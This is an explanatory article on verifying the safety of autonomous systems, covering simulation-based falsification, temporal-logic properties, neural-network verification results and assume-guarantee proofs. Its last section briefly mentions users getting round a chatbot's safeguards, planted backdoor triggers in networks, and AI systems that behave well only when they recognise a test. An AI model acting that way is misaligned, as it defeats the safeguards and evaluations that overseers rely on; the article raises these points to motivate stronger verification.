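# Black-box, grey-box and formal verification of the safety of autonomous systems

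## What it means to show that an autonomous system is safe

An autonomous system is a machine whose software decides how to move or act without a person at the controls, such as a self-driving car, a pilotless aircraft or a ship that steers itself. These machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical equipment interact over time. Their mistakes can kill people, so makers have to gather evidence of safety before the machines go into service, a process called safety validation. Some of this evidence can come from formal verification, which uses a model of the system and its surroundings to prove mathematically that no allowed circumstance leads to an accident. Such a proof is often infeasible for large systems, so testers instead run the system in simulation, look for circumstances in which it fails, and try to estimate how often those would arise.

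The United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). A computer cannot check a simulated run against words like "competent" or "unreasonable" until someone has turned them into a precisely stated problem.

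### The parts of the problem

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives a common statement of that problem. A small invented example shows its parts. A car with automatic braking nears a pedestrian crossing as someone steps off the kerb. A simulator runs 5 seconds of the encounter in 50 steps of 0.1 seconds.

The system under test is the car's braking software. The environment is everything the software has to deal with: the road, the pedestrian and the physics of the car's own motion. At each step t the environment has a state sₜ, here the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian. The sequence of states in one run is the state trajectory s. At every step the tester can vary the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's distance sensor. The values the tester can vary at step t are called the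 disturbance xₜ, and the sequence of all 50 pairs is the disturbance trajectory x. Corso and colleagues call whatever picks the disturbances the "adversary", which in practice is usually a search algorithm.

They hold the system and the environment fixed, so that disturbances are the only way to change what happens. A function f then turns each disturbance trajectory into a state trajectory:

s = f(x), or one step at a time, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

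Disturbances also have a probability model p(x), specified by experts or fitted to data. The adversary may choose any disturbances, and p(x) describes how likely they are in the real world. In a published study of almost the same scene, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) gave pedestrians' accelerations and the sensor errors a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, which assumes that a pedestrian on average holds course. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is and on whether the person is paying attention. Any estimate of how likely a failure is depends on such modelling assumptions.

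If each of the two disturbances has 10 levels, the tester has 10 × 10 = 100 choices at each step. Over 50 steps, that makes 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ disturbance trajectories. A computer that simulated a billion runs a second would need about 3 × 10⁸³ years to try them all. Doubling the length of the run squares the number, to 10²⁰⁰, while doubling the number of levels raises it to about 10¹³⁰. This example is also simpler than those studied in practice. Koren and colleagues varied six continuous quantities per pedestrian (two components of acceleration and four of sensor error). With 10 levels for each, a 100-step run with one pedestrian has 10⁶⁰⁰ disturbance trajectories. Nobody can check such a system by trying them all, so a proof has to cover the whole space without enumerating the trajectories, and a search has to use a good method for choosing the few it simulates.

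Testing on a real road is harder still, because physical tests are expensive and slow. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* adds that they offer limited controllability and observability. At the crossing, a test team can't produce a particular sensor error at the 31st tenth of a second or send a person in front of the car ten thousand times. Koren and colleagues accept that confidence in any car will involve road tests, but argue that these alone do not adequately cover the critical scenarios. The same is true of aircraft and ships, where a test that provokes the failure may destroy the craft.

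Simulation removes the danger and gives the tester full control, but every result is about the simulator, so the tester also needs evidence that the simulator is realistic. UN News reports that the UN rules require simulation, track testing and real-world trials together, and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The proposed UN Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it, combines the same three sources of evidence and calls for the manufacturer to assemble them in a documented safety case.

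### Safety properties and how to write them

A safety property states precisely that a certain bad event never happens, and a run that violates it is a failure. The bad event usually involves the environment as much as the system. For example, "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" concerns both the car and the pedestrian, so testers examine the system and its environment together rather than the braking software alone.

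Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction its usual form. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation, so one finite run is enough to refute the property. No finite run can refute a liveness property. If a car has sat at a crossing for an hour, it might still move in the next minute, so refuting the claim that it eventually gets past the crossing takes an argument about all possible continuations. Methods that look for failures by running simulations are therefore methods for safety properties.

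A car that never moves satisfies almost every safety property, but people also want a car to get where it is going. Much of this requirement can be expressed as safety properties by adding deadlines. For example, "The car gets past the crossing within 60 seconds" is a safety property in the technical sense because any violation can be identified at 60 seconds.

Plain English is too loose for a computer to evaluate, and testers mostly write properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For signals with real-number values, such as distances and speeds, the usual choice is signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Its smallest unit is a condition on a signal at one instant; *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) uses gap ≥ 6 as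 its example. Larger formulas join such conditions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators that range over an interval of time from a to b:

- □[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every instant from a to b, both ends included.
- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one or more instants from a to b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ comes true at some instant from a to b, and φ holds without a break up to then.

"Always" and "eventually" can each be defined in terms of the other. A property always holds if its opposite does not eventually hold, which is how *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines "always".

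With d for the separation between car and pedestrian in metres, the property for the crossing is

ψ = □[0,5] (d > 1)

or in words, at every moment of the 5 seconds the separation is more than 1 metre. Suppose d shrinks from 20 metres to 1.3 at its smallest and then grows again. The run satisfies ψ. If d touches 0.9 for an instant, the run is a failure, however well the car behaves afterwards. By the rule just given, a failure is a run for which ◇[0,5] (d ≤ 1) is true. The formula puts no condition on the sixth second. There is also a small trap in the time steps. A car doing 25 miles an hour covers about 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that evaluates d only at its 50 steps could miss a brief violation between two of them.

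Corso and colleagues write the absence of a near mid-air collision in STL as □[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100), where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally violate this property if they are 80 feet apart vertically, but not if they are 300 feet apart. STL operators can also be nested, as in Maler and Ničković's example of a signal that, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Besides true or false, STL yields a number called robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies the property and can guide a search.

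### Verification, validation and three tasks

Engineers distinguish between verifying and validating a system. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification shows that a product complies with its requirements, the "shall" statements in its specification, while validation shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it. At the crossing, engineers verify the car by checking whether it always stays more than 1 metre from the pedestrian, but to validate it they must also check whether 1 metre was the right distance to require. A car that passes a pedestrian at full speed with 1.5 metres to spare satisfies ψ, even though few pedestrians would consider it safe.

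Verification in this broad sense can rest on tests, analysis, inspection or demonstration, while formal verification is narrower and requires proof. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework of Corso and colleagues to ships. It distinguishes testing, which evaluates the property on a finite selection of parameters and inputs, from verification, which it defines as establishing the property for all of them. Ten million failure-free runs at the crossing would be a respectable test campaign, but they would cover at most one part in 10⁹³ of the disturbance trajectories.

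The terms vary in meaning from one literature to another. Corso and colleagues exclude formal verification from their survey of safety validation, whereas *Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats both formal methods and sampling as validation. Sitorus and colleagues note that writers on verification and writers on validation both count the search for counterexamples as part of their field. It is therefore safer to ask which task a result solved. Simulation-based methods address three tasks, and Corso and colleagues define each with a formula. They treat ψ as the set of state trajectories that satisfy the property, so f(x) ∉ ψ means that the run x produces is a failure.

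Falsification is the search for any one counterexample, a disturbance trajectory that causes a failure:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the counterexample with the highest probability:

arg max over x of p(x), such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often runs fail when disturbances come from the model p:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbance trajectories drawn from p.

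Some made-up numbers for the crossing show how much two failures can differ in probability. Suppose that at each step the most ordinary level of either disturbance has probability 0.3 and the most extreme level 0.001, all independent of one another. A falsification program might return a run in which the sensor is wrong by the maximum amount at all 50 steps while the pedestrian walks normally. This run is a valid counterexample, but its probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁶. Suppose the car also fails when the sensor behaves normally and the pedestrian lunges forward for five steps and otherwise walks normally. The probability of that run is about 10⁻⁶⁵, more than 10¹¹¹ times higher. An engineer would want to know about the lunge, but falsification does not guarantee finding it first. This is the main reason for the second task. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) argues that no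 one can feasibly build a car that avoids every accident, so the likely failures are the ones worth finding.

P_fail is the sum of p(x) over all the counterexamples, so the figure of 10⁻⁶⁵ for the likeliest one does not show how often the car fails. Even a run in which both disturbances stay at their most likely level throughout has a probability of only 0.3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Because there may be an enormous number of counterexamples, P_fail could be one in a thousand or one in a billion with the same likeliest counterexample. Corso and colleagues single out P_fail as the important quantity for acceptance and certification. It is hard to estimate because failures of a mature system are rare. They may also be of several unrelated kinds, a difficulty that *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls the "curse of multimodality". Finding only the most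 likely failure leaves the other kinds undiscovered, so some later work tries to sample from the whole distribution of failures.

### What the tester can use

A tester's access to the system's internals determines which of these tasks they can carry out and by what method. In white-box testing, the tester uses full knowledge of the internals, in the form of equations or a formal model. In black-box testing, the tester uses none of this knowledge and can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box testing uses partial knowledge. For example, the tester might know the braking rule but not the camera software that feeds it.

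These definitions classify a test by the information the tester uses, which may be less than the information available. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, but those techniques generally fail to scale to networks with millions or billions of weights. If the car at the crossing recognises pedestrians with a large network, a tester might have to treat it as a black box even if its maker published every weight. Another tester might use those weights to calculate how small changes in the image alter the output, without attempting a proof, and that would be grey-box work on the same system. Secrecy can also make a system a black box. Sitorus and colleagues describe ship simulations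 in which suppliers deliver their models as compiled code, partly to protect their intellectual property, so a tester sees only inputs and outputs.

Access to the simulator's state is separate from access to the system's code. At the crossing, the state includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. A tester may be able to read all of these at every step without seeing any of the braking code. A tester may also have the source code but a simulator that returns only one number at the end of a run, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Optimisation methods can work with that number alone, but methods that plan a route through the state space need access to the state. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which disturbances to apply, usually uses the state too.

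Koren and colleagues covered both situations in one study. One of their search programs used the relative positions and velocities of the car and pedestrians. The other had no access to the state and tracked only the random seeds it had fed in so far, which are numbers used to start a random number generator. Both programs treated the driving software as a black box. Seeds can stand in for the state because the disturbances account for all the randomness, so replaying the same seeds from the start returns the simulator to the same state. In the ship simulations of Sitorus and colleagues, the tester has access to part of the state, and the program stores earlier observations to make up for the rest.

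The Stanford AI Lab describes a test at the far end of this range, carried out on an aircraft collision avoidance system. The testers had no access to the simulator's state and controlled events only through a pseudorandom seed. They still found failures, and the lab suggests this approach for organisations that do not want to reveal anything about how their system works.

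## How formal verification works and what limits its scale

A proof of safety needs a mathematical model of the system, whereas a tester can find failures by varying only a random seed. The model usually consists of a set of states, some allowed starting states and a rule for which states can follow which. The reachable set contains every state the system can get into from an allowed start, and the system is safe in the model exactly when none of those states is unsafe. Properties with deadlines can be checked the same way once the model includes a clock.

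### Four ways to prove a property

Model checking examines every state that a finite model can reach. The model checker starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow in one step, until a round adds nothing new. If it finds an unsafe state, it traces the steps back to an initial state, and this path is a counterexample. Otherwise, the safety property holds for runs of any length.

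Suppose an engineer simplifies the pedestrian crossing to 200 possible gaps, 100 speeds and 3 braking modes. That makes 60,000 states, which a laptop can check quickly. The number of possible runs is astronomical, but they are all made up of the same 60,000 states. Adding a second pedestrian with 200 positions and 20 speeds raises the count to 240 million, and a third raises it to almost 10¹². Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Symbolic model checkers reduce the problem by storing a formula that describes many states at once, such as "gap above 12 and speed below 10", instead of listing each state. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and STORM calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state in models that include chance.

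In theorem proving, a person writes a mathematical argument and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The argument often rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every allowed step and rules out the unsafe event. For example, suppose the pedestrian stands still, d metres ahead of a car that travels at v metres per second and brakes at b metres per second squared. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it will stop d − v²/(2b) metres from the pedestrian. During braking, d and v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so their difference stays constant. If that difference exceeds 1 metre when braking begins, the car stops more than 1 metre from the pedestrian.

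With b = 6, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour needs 10.4 metres to stop, so it has to start braking with a gap of more than 11.4 metres. The argument covers every speed and every gap in continuous time, so it also rules out violations between time steps. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point to two large pieces of software verified with proof assistants, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system). Unlike a neural network, both consist of explicit rules that people wrote.

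Reachability analysis computes with sets of states instead of single states. If the gap is between 19 and 21 metres and the car closes it at a steady 11 to 11.5 metres per second, then a tenth of a second later the gap is between 17.85 and 19.9 metres. The exact reachable set usually has an awkward shape, so tools enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box or a zonotope (a symmetrical many-sided shape that a computer can store as a short list of vectors). The enclosure is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If it doesn't touch the unsafe region, neither does the exact set, which completes the proof. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states.

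Neural-network verification usually applies the same idea to a single pass through a network. The user supplies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool tries to show that every input in the set meets the condition. Most networks verified this way consist of weighted sums and a unit called a ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

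A verifier is sound if the property really holds in the model whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. PyRAT, a tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), is sound and complete for ReLU networks according to its developers, who say that its bounds always enclose the true outputs and that it always returns true or false given enough time. SobolBox, an entrant in the same competition, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, so its estimate can be too narrow. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". Even a sound proof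 applies only to the model, so a proof about a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared does not apply to the same car on ice.

### An example with two units

Take a network with one input x, anywhere from −1 to 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. Since x lies in [−1, 1] and y is the absolute value of x, the true maximum of y is 1. A tool that uses interval bounds works forwards from the input. It calculates that ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], then adds the two intervals to get [0, 2] for y. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the tool can only report "unknown". The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, when both could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

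Plain interval bounds can't prove that y stays below 1.5 over the whole input range at once, but they can if we split on the sign of x. If x is in [0, 1], the second unit is always 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. If x is in [−1, 0], the first unit is always 0 and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A ReLU is undecided if its input may fall on either side of zero. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. There can be fewer, as in the example, where one split settled both undecided units and left two cases instead of four.

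Better bounds can avoid the need for splitting. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1, and no splitting is needed to prove it. CROWN, a widely used family of methods, takes this approach. It bounds each ReLU with a line above and a line below, then carries these bounds through the network. In deeper networks, these bounds are also loose, so tools combine them with branch and bound, which splits only where the bounds are inconclusive and drops a case as soon as its own bounds are tight enough.

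### Worst cases and typical cases

People who test autonomous systems as black boxes often justify it by saying that formal verification cannot handle large decision-making systems. This claim rests on several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

One is that the problem is provably hard. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with switches between discrete modes, as a car does when it goes from cruising to braking. *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, 1995) showed that reachability for general hybrid systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether such a system can get into a given state. No tool can therefore be sound, complete and certain to finish on every hybrid system. A sound tool that sometimes stops without an answer is still possible, and individual systems can still be easy to verify, as with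 the braking car, which needed only an invariant a few lines long.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the inputs a, b and c each equal 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when c is true and a and b are false, which violates the rule "a or b or not c", and outputs 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit for each rule can add up the violations, and some input makes the total zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

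In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included 100 networks built in roughly this way from random puzzles with up to 100 variables each. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations, yet four tools got all 100 networks right. Neither these puzzles nor the networks that engineers build to steer cars are chosen to be the hardest of their size.

A large number of possible runs does not rule out a proof either. The input x in the two-unit example takes infinitely many values, whereas the crossing has 10¹⁰⁰ disturbance trajectories, yet two cases covered every value of x. A proof takes a lot of computation when a tool needs many cases to get tight enough bounds, and the number of cases depends more on the system's structure than on the number of trajectories.

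The competition's results give some idea of how often this happens. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 sets. Each instance consisted of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94 per cent), proving that the condition held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. One set used 300-unit networks from aircraft collision avoidance. Three tools solved all 186 of its instances when allowed less than two minutes for each, although some had originally taken days or never finished.

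The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the other sets, in order of network size. Parameters are mostly weights.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
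| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generator of images of a vehicle ahead, with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone explains little about which instances a verifier can solve. The type of network and the size of the input set also matter. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network but barely three in five for the vision transformers, which are some 2,000 times smaller. A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but that set may not expose a tool that makes unsound claims, because the people who proposed it had removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

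These input sets are often tiny. In the transformer problems, each colour value in the image may change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Another set of problems covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. The competition's designers also adapted some networks to make them tractable, for example by cutting layers from the transformers and replacing the main part of an object detector with a much smaller one. Many instances are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved 46 per cent of the main track.

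Some hard instances remain unsolved even after a lot of computing time. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 instances from six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, and it ran out of time on 2,994. The 94 per cent is still good evidence that NP-completeness doesn't prevent useful proofs about networks with millions of parameters. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous systems, because almost all of these instances concern one pass through one network, whereas a car runs its network many times a second and its actions change the network's later inputs.

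### Errors that grow around the loop

A controller and its vehicle form a closed loop in which the state determines the action and the action changes the state. Any looseness in a bound at one step therefore becomes part of the starting set for the next. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1, and suppose the controller applies a correction u = −0.5x at each step, making the new distance x + u. The true distance halves at each step, so after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre.

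In the same calculation with interval bounds, the correction u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the interval for x gives a new distance between −1.5 and 1.5, which is wider than the starting interval. As with the two ReLUs, the calculation treats two quantities as independent when one determines the other: here, x determines u. This time the error multiplies at every step. After ten steps the bound is plus or minus 58 metres, so a good controller looks as if it might leave the road.

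Tools deal with this by tracking how u depends on x. If the program stores u as −0.5 times x, instead of as an interval, the sum simplifies to 0.5x and the bound shrinks. Zonotopes and similar shapes called star sets carry this dependence from one step to the next. A neural controller isn't exactly linear, so some error still enters at each step, and the tool can reduce it by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Ten pieces along each of 6 variables make a million boxes. A scene with a few road users would easily have 20 variables, which make 10²⁰ boxes.

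With an invariant, a verifier does not have to follow the loop step by step. In the lane example, one step takes every distance between −1 and 1 to one between −0.5 and 0.5, which is still inside the original interval. The same applies to every later step, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre however long it drives.

Finding an invariant for a complicated system is difficult. One approach is to train a second neural network to describe a candidate invariant and then verify it. A set of problems in the 2026 competition does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, combining the controller, the physics and the candidate invariant in a single network. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. The drone problems in the table use a related quantity called a Lyapunov function, which falls along every path the system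 can take, so the system has to settle down. These problems model the drone's physics with a small network that approximates the real equations, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

Refinement and invariants can limit the growth of error in loops with a handful of state variables. The problems in the competition are much simpler than a complete driving system in traffic.

### Camera images

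An engineer can state what a braking controller should do when the distance is 12 metres, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) consider this and network size the main difficulties with systems that rely on cameras. They think most state-of-the-art networks are too large to verify formally. The model must also include the camera and the weather, because they determine which image corresponds to which state of the world.

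One way round the problem is a perception contract, which leaves out the image and relates the true state directly to the network's estimate of it. In the lane example, suppose the controller corrects for an estimate that is wrong by e metres. The new distance is then x − 0.5(x + e), which is 0.5x − 0.5e. If x and e are both between −1 and 1, so is the result. A contract that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre is therefore enough to keep the car within 1 metre of the lane centre, regardless of the network's internal structure. Instead of setting a single error limit, contracts in published work allow larger errors in states where they do less harm. Mitra and colleagues report the use of such contracts in proofs about simulated lane keeping, automated landing and formation flight.

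The remaining step is to show that the network satisfies the contract. Mitra and colleagues point out that verification tools for neural networks can't do this, because the contract refers to the car's true position and the network receives only pixels. Researchers instead fit the contract to images for which the true position is known, from a simulator or an instrumented test drive, and measure how often the network's estimates satisfy it. The complete argument is therefore a proof with a statistical premise, which may fail if road conditions differ from those in the data, even though the proof is correct.

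The same technique can identify the conditions in which the system is safe. The researchers start with a wide range of conditions, try to find a contract that both fits the data and guarantees safety, and narrow the range if there is none. For automated landing, this gave ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the approach works. Other researchers use a table of how often the network confuses one state with another to build a probabilistic model of the system. They then calculate the chance that, for instance, a taxiing aircraft leaves the taxiway. They include confidence intervals because the frequencies in the table come from a limited sample.

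Another approach replaces the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce the image that belongs to a given state. Joining it to the controller makes one larger network whose inputs are the state and a few numbers that represent variations in appearance. In the taxiing problems in the table, the four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The tools proved that the controller's output stays within a narrow band around a simple linear formula for 59 of the 60 instances and found a counterexample for the other. Later calculations about the aircraft's path can then use the formula in place of the network. The proof is feasible because it deals with four input dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. But it covers only the images that the generator produces, and how much these differ from what a real camera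 records has to be tested.

### A proof about steering in fog

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues published a proof about end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands. The networks controlled only the steering of a car that drove at a constant 20 miles an hour in the simulator CARLA, on a highway and on an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks were small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs in five layers.

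The disturbances came from pairs of images. At each of many points along the road, they rendered the view in clear conditions and again, from exactly the same position, in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every mixture of the two:

image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

Each image at a given point on the road depends only on the number s, so they divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value in each piece. They averaged the worst deviations along the road and issued a certificate if the average was below about 0.84 degrees of steering angle.

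The urban road had 133 such points, and s could take a different value at each. Ten values per point would give 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation still took only minutes, because the average is a sum of separate contributions from each point. It is largest when every contribution is largest, so 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds per network and condition cover all the combinations.

The method certified five of the twelve combinations of network, road and condition, excluding the clear-weather cases, where there was nothing to prove. All five stayed in lane in simulated driving tests. Of the seven without a certificate, five left the lane. The other two were the network trained in all conditions, driving on the urban road once in fog and once at night. For these, Ghalan and colleagues found settings of s that varied from point to point and pushed the average past the limit, so the failure to certify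 them wasn't merely due to a loose bound. No ordinary drive would produce such a pattern, because fog in the simulator is uniform along the road.

The computed steering deviation can be larger at an intermediate strength of low sun than at full strength. For the network trained only in clear weather, on the urban road, the deviation was 0.37 of the limit in full low sun but 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60. A check of only the fully degraded image would therefore have passed the network. But the drives in which this network left its lane took place in full low sun, where the computed deviation was well within the limit. Its failure there must have some other cause that the average deviation does not capture. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run test drives at the intermediate strengths.

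They proved a limit on average steering deviation, over blends of two rendered images, at positions fixed in advance. They did not prove that the car stays in its lane, because the calculation doesn't follow the car as it drifts and the view changes. To get from a steering deviation to a lane departure, they assumed that an error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car corrects it, a figure fitted to the highway drives and reused on the other road. A half-and-half blend of clear and foggy images may also differ from what a camera would record in thin fog. They had to leave out rain because its random streaks can't be represented as a blend of two fixed images. Within those limits, the work covers a continuous range of conditions for a camera-based steering network, which testing cannot do, and the networks are much larger than the 300-unit examples on which the field began.

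### Components that nobody will disclose

The steering proof required access to the trained weights. A supplier may refuse to hand over weights or source code, as the suppliers of ship models in the previous section do. The customer then can't carry out the proof, but the supplier still can, and so can an outside assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement. A supplier could also guarantee a contract for its component, such as a maximum error in measured distance. The ship or car maker would then have to prove that the whole system is safe if the contract holds, and either trust the supplier that the component meets the contract or test whether it does.

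A proof that others can check would reduce the need for trust. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal for the competition is to require any tool that reports a proof to produce it in a form that a separate program can verify. Whoever runs the check still needs the network. When even the maker lacks access to a component, some methods combine a proof about the known part with data from the unknown one, and these belong with grey-box testing. Unlike the other obstacles, secrecy limits who can do the proof but doesn't affect whether one exists.

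### Other people on the road

A proof about a car also has to assume something about how other road users behave. The braking argument assumed that the pedestrian was standing still. If the pedestrian may do anything at all, the property can't be proved because it is false. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour needs 10.4 metres to stop, and someone may step out 5 metres ahead. A useful assumption has to exclude some behaviour without excluding what people actually do. Physics sets firm limits on how fast a person can run, but no comparable law determines whether they look before crossing.

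Assume-guarantee proofs make explicit how a system's safety depends on its environment, by taking the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system is safe". Engineers can use the same form to split up a large system. They prove each part safe on assumptions about the others, then show that the parts satisfy those assumptions. This also helps with scale because no single proof has to cover the whole system.

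A computer can even derive the assumption. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that analyses the taxiing aircraft without its camera or perception network and lets the estimated position take any value. The method then finds the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. Any network that meets this condition is safe to use, and any other could lead to a violation in the model.

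The condition can also serve as a runtime monitor, a program that checks the assumption while the system operates and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response if the assumption fails. The monitor has access only to the same estimates as the controller, not to the aircraft's true position, so the researchers restricted the condition to those estimates. Because the monitor has to be safe with less information, it will sometimes stop a run that would have gone well.

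Monitors are useful only if there is time to react. A monitor could detect that a pedestrian at the crossing is moving faster than the proof assumed, but that is too late if the car is already 8 metres away at 25 miles an hour. Designers can have the car slow down whenever the assumption might soon fail, but a car that does so too readily will hold up traffic at every crossing. Assume-guarantee reasoning turns an unknown environment into a stated condition that people can examine and monitor. The car's safety then depends on how often that condition holds on real roads.

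### Extending proof to advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this approach for AI systems in general, including future ones more capable than people. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Within the world model, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least establishes a sound bound on the probability of harm. The paper uses "safety" for any especially important requirement on behaviour, which is broader than the term's usual meaning in formal methods.

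Their argument begins with the weakness of tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A network could also contain a planted trigger that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. A statistical estimate holds only as long as conditions stay the same. An estimate based on a million trouble-free miles by a self-driving car may no longer apply if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The problem is worse for a system that might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

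One objection to formal verification is that the world is too complicated to model. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and that applying it to the physical world requires a detailed model and precise measurements of the starting conditions. He doubts that anyone will obtain either for the dangers that worry people most, such as those involving human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They write that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

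They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Where people are involved, it can allow a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover each one. They also argue that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula also shows how much the guarantee depends on the quality of the model. With steps of a tenth of a second and ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 96 per cent over an hour and under 3 per cent over a hundred hours. The real system may do far better, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

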